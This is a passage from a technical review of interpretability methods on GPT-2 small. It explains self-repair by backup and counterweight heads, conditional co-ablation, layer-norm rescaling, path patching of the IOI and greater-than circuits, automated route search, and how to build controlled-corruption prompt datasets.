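The joint loss of 1.30 is almost twice the sum of the eleven single losses. If the main heads and the backups are treated as two groups, their interaction is 1.30 − (0.28 + 0.30) = +0.72, the superadditive pattern expected of interchangeable parts. The random control suggests that ablating eleven heads does not by itself produce this pattern, but the paper describes that control only as approximately additive, so its spread is unknown. The model does not rely only on these eleven heads, since about half of the logit difference remains after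 the joint ablation and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right.

### Ranking candidate backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proposes a way to find backups that nobody has documented. The researcher supplies a primary set, here the three main name movers, and the method ranks every other head by how much its importance grows when that set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all tokens at the answer position.
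2. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure the size of the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits again, as a new baseline.
4. Ablate each candidate in addition to the primary set and measure the size of the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

Let v(t) be the change in the logit of token t, p(t) the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ the average change weighted by those probabilities. The size of the change on one prompt is then:

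size = sum over tokens t of p(t) × [v(t) − v̄]²

The method averages the size of the logit changes over prompts. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, logit changes of +1 and −1 have a size of 1, while changes of +1 and +1 have a size of 0 because they leave the probabilities unchanged. The measure can be computed without specifying a correct answer, so it also includes effects on tokens other than the two names.

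The subtraction in step 5 removes any importance a head already had in the intact model. A head that matters equally before and after the ablation therefore scores zero, while a backup head that has no effect in the intact model scores its full effect after the ablation. No measurement of a single head in the intact model is guaranteed to distinguish such a backup from a head that never matters. The paper proves this with a small example in which both heads have the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero until the primary set is ablated.

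On 96 IOI prompts, the paper tested whether several rankings of the 141 remaining heads placed the eight documented backup heads above the others. Each ranking's score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
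| Effect of ablating the head after the primary set | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top 20. The result held with other replacement values (0.974 for mean ablation and 0.961 for resample ablation).

A control tested whether any disruption of similar size would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the control used the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, depth and size of the change to the logits. Using these as the primary set lowered the score on new prompts to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

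These backup heads can also be found without ablation. Their outputs tend to be large on the same prompts as those of the main name movers, and ranking heads by this correlation in the intact model scored 0.93. This ranking was less accurate at picking a set of eight heads whose removal had the same effect as removing the documented backups.

High ranks do not prove that the backups cause the repair, so the paper also reports a test in which the name movers were ablated while the backups were held at their intact outputs. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than ablating the name movers alone. The additional drop was 0.90 when the method's own top eight heads were held instead, and 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37 for eight random heads. The evidence for the top eight is good, but the documented backups are less clearly separated from the noisy random control.

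### Middle-layer heads are harder to replace

Most of this evidence concerns the last stage of the IOI circuit. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, the logit difference fell by 1.31. Ablating the induction heads lowered it by 1.34, and ablating the main name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Backup name movers can replace the main ones, but both probably need the signal from the earlier heads to select the right name, so the backups can't compensate when that signal is missing.

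The ranking method is also less informative for middle layers. The paper measured how much each head contributed to the repair by holding it at its intact output after an ablation, and compared these measurements with the method's ranking. The average rank correlation was +0.20 when the primary set was the name movers but only +0.07 when it was the S-inhibition heads. Researchers who use the method on a middle layer should therefore treat its top candidates as hypotheses and test each one.

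### Weaker opposition from later components

A later component can offset an ablation without changing how it works. Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later head writes −0.4 times that amount, or −0.8, in response, so that together they contribute 1.2. Ablating the name mover removes both its 2.0 and the −0.8 that depended on it. The logit difference therefore falls by 1.2 rather than 2.0, even though no backup head has taken over.

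Head 10.7 behaves roughly like this. In their study of copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, so when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", it has less of a prediction to suppress.

Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in neurons. Small sets of neurons in late MLPs, which they call anti-erasure neurons, counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. They attributed self-repair partly to these neurons and partly to layer normalisation. For their ablations, they used activations from general text instead of matched prompts for one task, and they concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call Rushing and Nanda's study the most systematic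 so far but dispute that conclusion.

### Rescaling by layer normalisation

If ablating a head makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, which increases the contribution of everything left in the stream. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0, with 0.5 from one head and 2.5 from everything else. If the stream is 4% smaller without the head, the remaining 2.5 becomes 2.5 / 0.96 = 2.60. The logit difference then drops by 0.40 instead of 0.50, so rescaling hides a fifth of the head's contribution. If the head's output pointed against the rest of the stream, removing it could make the stream larger, and the drop would then be more than 0.50.

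*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how much rescaling contributes to this compensation by repeating its ablations in GPT-2 small with every normalisation factor fixed at its value in the intact model. The documented backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance, so rescaling accounted for about a fifth of it. The score for finding these heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because rescaling had increased the importance of the other heads more than that of the backups.

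Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the rescaling from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying factor with a fixed average in one normalisation block at a time and fine-tuned the model between removals. GPT-2 small then had a loss of 3.08 on held-out text, compared with 3.01 for a control fine-tuned for just as long with normalisation in place. The model therefore depends very little on the rescaling.

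They then calculated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in two ways, either keeping the normalisation factor fixed or subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. The two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the direct effect in the original GPT-2 small, and agreed exactly in the version without layer normalisation.

Algebraically, the difference between the two calculations is the rescaling of everything else in the stream. The 49% figure means that this rescaling is large compared with what a typical head writes directly to the logits. The figure is not the share of self-repair that rescaling explains, because it also includes cases where rescaling makes the damage worse. A researcher could measure that share by running the same ablation in the versions of the model with and without layer normalisation. Any compensation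 left in the version without it would have to come from other components, although fine-tuning may have changed those components slightly.

### Self-repair as the release of an existing response

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later component already responds to an earlier one in the intact model, and that this response is fixed by the weights. On this account, ablating the earlier component only changes the signal, and the later component's output changes in proportion. The term "backup" suggests instead a component that switches on when another fails.

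They test this with an adjustable intervention. Take a prompt and its matched partner, on which a component's activations are a and a′. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is +1 if the component keeps its original value, −1 if it is given its value from the partner prompt, and 0 at the midpoint between them, where its value carries no information about which of the two prompts the model is processing. The table gives the doses for two invented pairs of prompts.

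| Replacement value | Pair with activations 5 and 3 | Pair with activations 4.2 and 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Own value | +1 | +1 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean over a reference set, 4.3 | +0.3 | +2 |
| Zero | −4 | −41 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation are therefore points on the same scale, but the researcher doesn't choose where they fall. Resample ablation falls at a random point that depends on which prompt supplied the activation. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating heads 9.6 and 9.9 gave median doses very close to 0, but the dose was outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the prompt pairs for 9.6 and 8% for 9.9.

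Within that range, Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × λ

A later component's contribution is the amount the score falls when its activation is replaced with the one from the partner prompt. If the slope of this contribution against the strength of the earlier signal is negative, the component is a "counterweight", which contributes more as the signal weakens. A positive slope indicates a relay, which contributes less as the signal weakens.

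The main evidence comes from four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to changes in those neurons: 52 counteracted the change and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also explained 65% to 91% of the variance at +0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model.

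A smaller test on GPT-2 small changed heads 9.6 and 9.9 together on 300 pairs of IOI prompts and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven of the ten responded roughly linearly, all as counterweights whose contributions rose as the signal fell. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, so removing the signal raises its contribution by about 0.89 logits. The slopes of the five backups among the seven add up to only −0.31. In this experiment, the weaker opposition from head 10.7 compensated for more of the lost signal than the five backups combined.

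*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides some independent support for a proportional response. Reducing the output of the main name movers in four equal steps raised the average loss from ablating one documented backup from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, as a proportional response would predict. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and heads that switched on at different thresholds could produce a similar pattern.

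Head 10.6's behaviour is harder to explain as a proportional response to the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that its direct contribution tripled, from +0.07 to +0.21, after zero ablation of the main name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, which was not reliably different from zero. The two experiments used different replacement values and measures, so both results can be correct.

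The evidence that the response is linear is also weaker than the evidence that there is a response. In the four larger models, a slightly curved line better predicted the responses at the extra test doses, which lay between the fitted ones. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only under ablation. Their account explains head 10.7 well, but their main study covers one task at one token position, and ten heads on IOI are too few to show that the account holds for self-repair in general.

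### What to measure before calling a layer unimportant

If ablating a middle layer changes little, a researcher should make several further measurements before concluding that the behaviour doesn't depend on it:

- **Changes in later components.** Compare the direct contribution of every later head and MLP before and after the ablation. Large changes that cancel out are a sign of self-repair, as in the IOI example, where contributions of more than 2 logits moved between heads while the total fell by 0.28.
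- **The loss with suspected backups held fixed.** Ablate the layer while keeping these components at their intact outputs. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, because it would also block the heads through which a middle layer normally acts.
- **The loss with normalisation factors held fixed.** This removes the part of the compensation that comes from rescaling.
- **The joint loss with candidate backups.** Rank the candidates by conditional co-ablation on one set of prompts, ablate them together with the layer on another set, and compare the interaction with that of random heads from the same layers. The comparison should include the spread of the random sets.
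- **The response to partial ablation.** Move the layer's output towards its replacement in steps and repeat with a second replacement value. A loss near zero at one dose may be a point where opposing effects happen to cancel.

A layer that shows no effect in any of these tests is much more likely to be unimportant on the chosen prompts. Joint ablation can still miss a backup component that matters only when several others are also ablated.

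## Evidence from path patching

Ablation and activation patching change a component's output for every later component. They can show that head 7.9 matters for IOI, but not whether it acts directly on the logits, on the name movers in layers 9 and 10, or on another head in layer 8. Path patching changes only the signal from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver) and leaves the sender's other routes unchanged.

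### The four passes

Wang and colleagues developed the method to find the IOI circuit. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Testing whether head 7.9 acts on the queries of head 9.9 takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of 7.9.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
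3. Run the clean prompt again with the corrupted output of 7.9 in place and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record the query that 9.9 would compute at the last position.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one, and let all later components recompute.

The score is the logit difference in the fourth pass minus the clean logit difference. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and each corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. A large drop means the route carries information the model needs for the task.

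In the third pass the heads are frozen, but the MLPs and the normalisation steps are recomputed. Three blocks lie between head 7.9 and the input to layer 9: MLP 7, attention layer 8 and MLP 8. A signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives eight routes. Freezing the heads of layer 8 closes the four routes that go through them. The other four go through one MLP, both or neither, and all of them count as direct in this method. If 7.9 also influences 9.9 by changing the output of head 8.6, the score doesn't include that part of its influence.

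The fourth pass freezes nothing after the receiver. The altered query changes the output of head 9.9, and that change can reach the logits by any route, including through the heads of layers 10 and 11. Self-repair can therefore still hide part of the effect.

### Queries, keys and values

A sender can affect a later head's queries, keys and values separately. The head computes its query at the position where it writes its output, and its keys and values at the positions it attends to, so a researcher has to choose a position as well as a query, key or value input.

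Suppose head 9.9 attends only to "Mary" and the first "John", and its attention score for "Mary" is 2 higher. The softmax then gives the names weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the head adds 3 times the difference between these weights to the logit difference, it contributes 3 × 0.76 ≈ 2.3. If patching the query makes the two scores equal, each name gets a weight of 0.5 and the contribution falls to zero, even though the values are intact. Patching the values instead would leave the weights unchanged but change what the head copies.

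Patching the whole output of a sender adds together its effects along different paths, so they can cancel. For example, Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.1 and 3.0 in the IOI circuit help the model through the values of the S-inhibition heads but have the opposite effect through the keys of those heads.

### Telling series from parallel

The earlier hypothetical example ablated attention layer 5 while holding layer 7 at its clean output. The complementary test changes layer 5's output only in the input to layer 7. The table gives the resulting changes in the logit difference for three invented arrangements, including the earlier example, which is the mixed one.

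| Where the change to layer 5 arrives | In series | In parallel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every later component | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Only layer 7 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Everything except layer 7 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

The two partial effects add up neatly here, but in a real network they often don't.

Patching the path from layer 5 to layer 7 also distinguishes a chain from a joint requirement, which joint ablation cannot do. If a head in layer 9 needs signals from both layer 5 and layer 7, the patch doesn't change the logit difference, because layer 7 doesn't use layer 5's output. If layer 7 partly counteracts layer 5, the same patch raises the logit difference.

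Path patching can give a result of zero even when an earlier layer affects a later one through the layers between them. If layer 5 affects layer 7 only through the heads of layer 6, freezing those heads blocks the effect. To detect it, the researcher has to test the links from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7, or leave layer 6 free to recompute.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each stage, they tried every earlier head as a sender, kept those with a large effect, and used them as the next receivers.

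| Receiver | Position in the prompt | Senders with large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; also 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right name |
| Queries of the name movers | last token | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 |

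Path patching identifies a sender but doesn't show what the sender does, so each stage needed further tests. The name movers attended to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP and passed it through a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

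The second stage of path patching identified four S-inhibition heads in the middle layers. These heads attended from the last token to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Patching the paths from all four heads to the name movers' queries at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

Two kinds of head provide input to the S-inhibition heads. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token just after the first "John", where the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write their output. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads, but no head had a significant effect through the queries.

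Wang and colleagues present the effects of individual routes as heatmaps. To estimate how much each group of heads matters, they kept only the circuit working normally, mean-ablated one group within it, and measured the logit difference. The intact circuit had a logit difference of 2.62 in these runs, lower than in their main faithfulness test, so the figures are best compared with one another.

| Group ablated within the circuit | Heads | Logit difference |
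|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.62 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |
| Heads that work against the right name | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 |

Ablating the S-inhibition heads removes 91% of the score, while ablating the name movers removes only 19% because backup heads replace them. With all four S-inhibition heads ablated, restoring 8.10 alone adds 0.77 to the score, 7.9 adds 0.68, 8.6 adds 0.62 and 7.3 adds 0.19. These gains sum to 2.26, close to the 2.38 gained by restoring all four. This suggests that the four heads mostly work in parallel, although two are in layer 7 and two in layer 8.

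Wang and colleagues did not use the name movers' keys as receivers, because they thought that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about the task. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced the keys by a different method and found that very early layers add important features to the "Mary" position.

Franco and Crovella's method needs no corrupted prompt. They split a head's attention score into 64 terms, using a singular value decomposition of the matrix that combines queries and keys. When the head attends strongly to one token, usually 20 or fewer of these terms, and often only two or three, account for the score. They then look for earlier heads that write in the directions those terms depend on.

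The trace started from the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts. Head 8.6 stood out as a contributor to both 9.9 and 10.0, as did heads 7.3 and 7.9 for 9.9. When limited to the most frequent connections, the trace included 69% of the heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. This overlap is useful support for the middle-layer connections because the two methods have different weaknesses. The trace also suggests that the published diagram omits some heads, such as 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

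Franco and Crovella also compared removing a signal only at the receiver with removing it from the sender's output, which affects every later component. For some connections, removing it only at the receiver did more damage. They suggest that components in between had modified the signal when it was removed at the source. A small total effect can therefore hide a larger effect on one receiver, which is a good reason to measure a route separately.

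### A signal in one or two dimensions

The S-inhibition heads each write vectors of 768 numbers, but only a small part of each vector seems to direct the name movers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for this part in the model's weights. They started with a measure of how strongly one matrix's output overlaps with another's input:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

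Here W₁ is the matrix that determines what the sender writes, W₂ is the matrix that determines how the receiver uses it, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, where pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues split the sending head's matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. One component of head 8.6 had a composition score with the queries of head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. The duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with the S-inhibition heads through two components. They did not find a similarly small channel between the previous-token and induction heads, so not every connection in the circuit is this simple.

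Deleting one component at a time from the weights tests whether the model uses these directions. The score was the attention that head 9.9 gives to "Mary" minus the attention it gives to the first "John". Deleting the dominant component usually lowered this score by 7–14%, though the effect was weak for head 7.3. These drops are modest, but each deletion removes only one of 64 components from one of four heads that do similar work.

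A stronger test replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of the single direction. A multiple of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and the opposite sign made it avoid the second. This happened whichever names the sentence contained, so the direction carries a position signal. Control directions from unrelated heads, or from other components of the same head, did not have this effect.

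Merullo and colleagues also patched these directions between closely matched prompts. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5% on average but reversed the model's choice on only 35% of the prompts. Other researchers had used gradient descent to find a direction optimised specifically to change the answer. Patching that direction instead reduced the logit difference by 111.5% and reversed 45.1% of the choices.

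As described earlier, patching a direction can activate something the model doesn't normally use. The deletion test provides some protection against this, because deleting a direction that is dormant in the intact model would make no difference. The deletions show that the model does use the direction, though they also suggest that no single direction carries most of the signal.

The same channel also matters in another task, where a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one, and asks for the missing one. Setting three S-inhibition components according to the missing object's position raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. This shows that the signal can select among more than two candidates, although control became less precise at around nine or ten objects. It doesn't make the model better at the task, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose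 the setting.

### The greater-than circuit

The IOI circuit consists only of attention heads, but path patching can also trace routes through MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used it in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

The model's score is the total probability of the two-digit years after the start year, minus the total probability of the start year and those before it. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. The corrupted prompt changes only the last two digits of the start year, replacing them with "01", so "1732" becomes "1701". A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and stops ruling out the years from 02 to 32.

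Hanna and colleagues first patched each component's route to the logits and found the largest effects from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. They then made each MLP a receiver in turn, starting with the last. The number of routes grew as they moved to earlier MLPs. For MLP 10, they patched two routes from a sender together, one going from MLP 10 straight to the logits and the other passing through MLP 11 first. MLP 8 has eight routes to the logits, because the signal can pass through or skip each of the three later MLPs.

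The MLPs depended heavily on earlier MLPs. MLP 9 also depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Six of the circuit's seven heads are in the middle layers, and two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the induction heads of the IOI circuit. These heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. Their outputs favour the start year, while MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years after it. The MLPs therefore seem to perform the comparison, using information from the heads.

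Path patching also showed how the MLPs divide between working in series and in parallel:

| MLP | Drop from patching its direct route to the logits | Drop from patching its routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs, while MLP 10 acts mainly on the logits. Patching the whole output of either MLP would show that it matters but not how it acts.

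To test the full circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real prompt only to the routes in the circuit and the "01" prompt to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original model's score. In the reverse test, the circuit received the "01" prompt and everything else received the real one. The score fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to years it should have ruled out than to valid ones. These results are good evidence that the circuit is sufficient for most of the behaviour on these prompts and that the rest of the model can't replace it.

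The circuit in these tests begins at the seven heads. Hanna and colleagues then traced the heads' values back to MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, at the position of the start year. This longer circuit scored 71.5%, only slightly lower than the circuit without these routes. In this test, however, they let the heads' queries keep their normal input. Corrupting the queries and keys lowered performance by 15%, because the heads attend less strongly to the start year when it is 01, although the strength of attention was supposed to be constant across prompts.

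The same circuit kept 98.8% of the performance on prompts about when something "started" and "ended", and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. It kept only 67.8% on a rising sequence of years, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit on prompts where a later year is wrong. When a sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year, using the same components.

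### Testing a whole set of routes

Searching backwards from the output tests each route separately, but a localisation claim is about all the routes together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to test whole claims, as described earlier.

The difficulty is that routes share components. In a small network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, the output is:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

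The input x reaches the output by four routes, and f₀ is part of two of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy the shared parts of the network until every route has its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The copied network gives the normal output when all four inputs are the same. To test a hypothesis, the researcher gives the real input to the routes hypothesised to be important and the corrupted input to the rest.

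Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. The real input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, so the normal output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12 and the corrupted output is 0. In the table, the unexplained effect is the distance from 12, and the proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of the unexplained effect to the total effect of 12.

| Routes named as important | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
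|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| The two that end in f₁ | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| All except the route through f₀ and then f₁ | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| None | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The third hypothesis includes three of the four routes but explains less than the second, which includes two. Averaging the size of each error over many pairs of inputs stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, as they can when a test compares only the average scores of the circuit and the model.

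Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They first tested the routes in the standard explanation, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head, then added others in stages:

| Routes named as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Adding each token's own information by way of the other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
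| Adding information about the last three tokens, to match longer phrases | 55.2% |
| Adding routes that let one head favour tokens likely to be repeated | 73.5% |

The standard explanation's claims about values, queries and keys explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. Claims that each look reasonable can therefore explain the whole mechanism poorly. This two-layer model is much simpler than GPT-2 small, so the percentages don't carry over. But the IOI diagram contains the same kind of link, from head 4.11 to head 5.5, and this result suggests that the induction head may need more than that link.

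The score measures only whether the named routes are sufficient. A hypothesis can therefore score 100% while leaving out components that do the same work as those it names, such as the second of two identical circuits in parallel. The usual preference for smaller circuits would then favour the incomplete hypothesis.

### Automated search over whole routes

GPT-2 small has far too many routes to test individually. In each layer, a route can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip attention, and can pass through or skip the MLP. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, routes through the model's 12 layers. The count would be higher still if it distinguished token positions or the three inputs to each head.

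*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. Other automatic methods usually score one connection at a time, so each score combines the effects of every route that uses that connection. IPE follows a change along a single route. It calculates how the first component's output would change, adds only that change to the next component's input, recalculates that component's output, and continues until it reaches the logits.

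In the two-block network above, replacing the input to the route through f₀ and f₁ changes the output of f₀ from 2 to 0. The input to f₁ therefore falls from 3 to 1, and its output from 9 to 1. The effect of the route is −8, which matches the effect left unexplained when the hypothesis omits the route.

The search starts at the logits and extends routes backwards. It drops a partial route when its effect is below a chosen threshold, on the assumption that no extension of it would have a larger effect. This assumption can fail when extensions cancel out. If two extensions change the score by +2 and −2, their combined effect may be close to zero, and the search would discard both. This could happen in the IOI circuit, which contains heads with opposing effects.

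On IOI, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' manual circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. These figures don't measure how many other components the search selected. The gap shows that it is much harder to agree on connections than on components, even for the most studied circuit in GPT-2 small. It isn't clear whether the search or the manual circuit is wrong, because the manual circuit may include connections that matter little.

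Brunello and colleagues also entered their method in a public benchmark, which measures the distance between a circuit's performance and the model's. With matched counterfactual inputs, the distance for GPT-2 small on IOI was 0.02, the same as for a method that patches connections exactly. Deleting each route's contribution instead gave 0.28. On Qwen-2.5, a larger model, even the better version had a distance of 0.57, while the best method in the comparison reached 0.01. They suspect that the search found too few connections in the deeper model.

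The benchmark scores connections, so testing the method on it required converting each route's score into scores for its connections and adding these up where routes overlapped. The good result on GPT-2 small therefore supports the method as a way of finding important connections, but is weaker evidence that the individual routes are correct.

### Frozen components and unnatural mixtures

Two studies can report different direct effects for the same component because they froze different parts of the model. Wang and colleagues counted influence that passes through MLPs as direct, while Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as a separate component. A head that acts entirely through MLP 10 would have a large direct effect under the first definition and none under the second.

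Every arrow in the IOI diagram connects two heads, but an arrow from a middle-layer head to a name mover may depend on the MLPs between them. Ablating any single MLP after the first had little effect on the task, whereas ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the MLPs are essential as a group.

Path patching also creates combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. In the two-block network, f₁ receives 3 on the real input and 0 on the corrupted one, but it receives 1 when only the route through f₀ is corrupted. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 might receive a query that combines a signal about "Carol" from head 7.9 with signals about "John" from the other S-inhibition heads. As with ablation, the logit difference could then drop because of misleading rather than missing information.

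Checking what the receiver does can help to distinguish a specific effect from general confusion. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention moved to the first "John", as expected if those heads normally suppress attention to that name. General confusion would be more likely to scatter attention over other tokens. Repeating the test with a different corrupted prompt is another useful check.

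Path patching can miss a redundant route, just as single ablations can miss a redundant component. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only by ablating the main ones and repeating the search, and the heads that feed layers 7 and 8 could also have undetected substitutes.

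## Controlled-corruption datasets

Activation patching and path patching both compare a model's runs on two prompts. If a component has the same output in both runs, copying that output from one to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Patching can therefore only show how the model uses information that differs between the prompts, so the choice of edit determines what the experiment tests. A controlled corruption changes one chosen piece of information in the prompt and keeps the rest fixed.

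### What each edit can trace

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation traces how it represents the language. Another pair, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", can identify components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

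The IOI task allows several edits too. The table shows only the names, in order, and the clean prompt is "John, Mary … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | Which name repeats, and whether it first appeared in first or second place |
| Mary, John … Mary | Which name repeats, but not its place |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | The names, but not their arrangement |
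| John, Mary … Alice | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | All of these |

The choice of corruption can determine whether the middle layers appear to matter. In Zhang and Nanda's single-head tests, described earlier, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" revealed the middle-layer heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, while replacing the first two names with unrelated ones revealed only heads in layers 9 to 11.

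A likely reason is that the second kind of corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so only a head that carries the name itself can bring it back. Restoring an S-inhibition head might direct the name movers to the right position, but that position would contain an unrelated name.

### Building a dataset

Suppose a researcher wants to know which heads carry information about which of two names repeats. The steps are:

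1. Write two prompts that differ only in that respect, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Mary" as its tenth token.
2. Use only names that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps whole, so that both prompts have 14 tokens and each position has the same grammatical role in both.
3. Write several templates, and use each name equally often as the repeated name and as the right answer, in both first and second place.
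4. Use each pair in both directions, so that each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.
5. Run the model on both prompts and keep the pair only if it gets both right.
6. Check that the two runs have identical activations at the first nine positions. Any difference there means that the prompts or the code are misaligned.

Wang and colleagues' 100 names form 9,900 ordered pairs. Combined with 15 templates, these give 148,500 matched pairs of prompts, even without varying the places and objects.

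A name that the tokenizer splits in two would shift every later token by one position. A patch at position 12 would then put the output for "gave" where the output for "a" belongs. Other tasks need similar restrictions. For greater-than, Zhang and Nanda kept only years that the tokenizer splits into the century and the last two digits. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, kept the number of tokens the same in every example's input and output.

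For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of equal-length prompts with different answers. One pair is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). This edit is less controlled than the IOI one because changing the name also changes all the other information the model encodes about the person.

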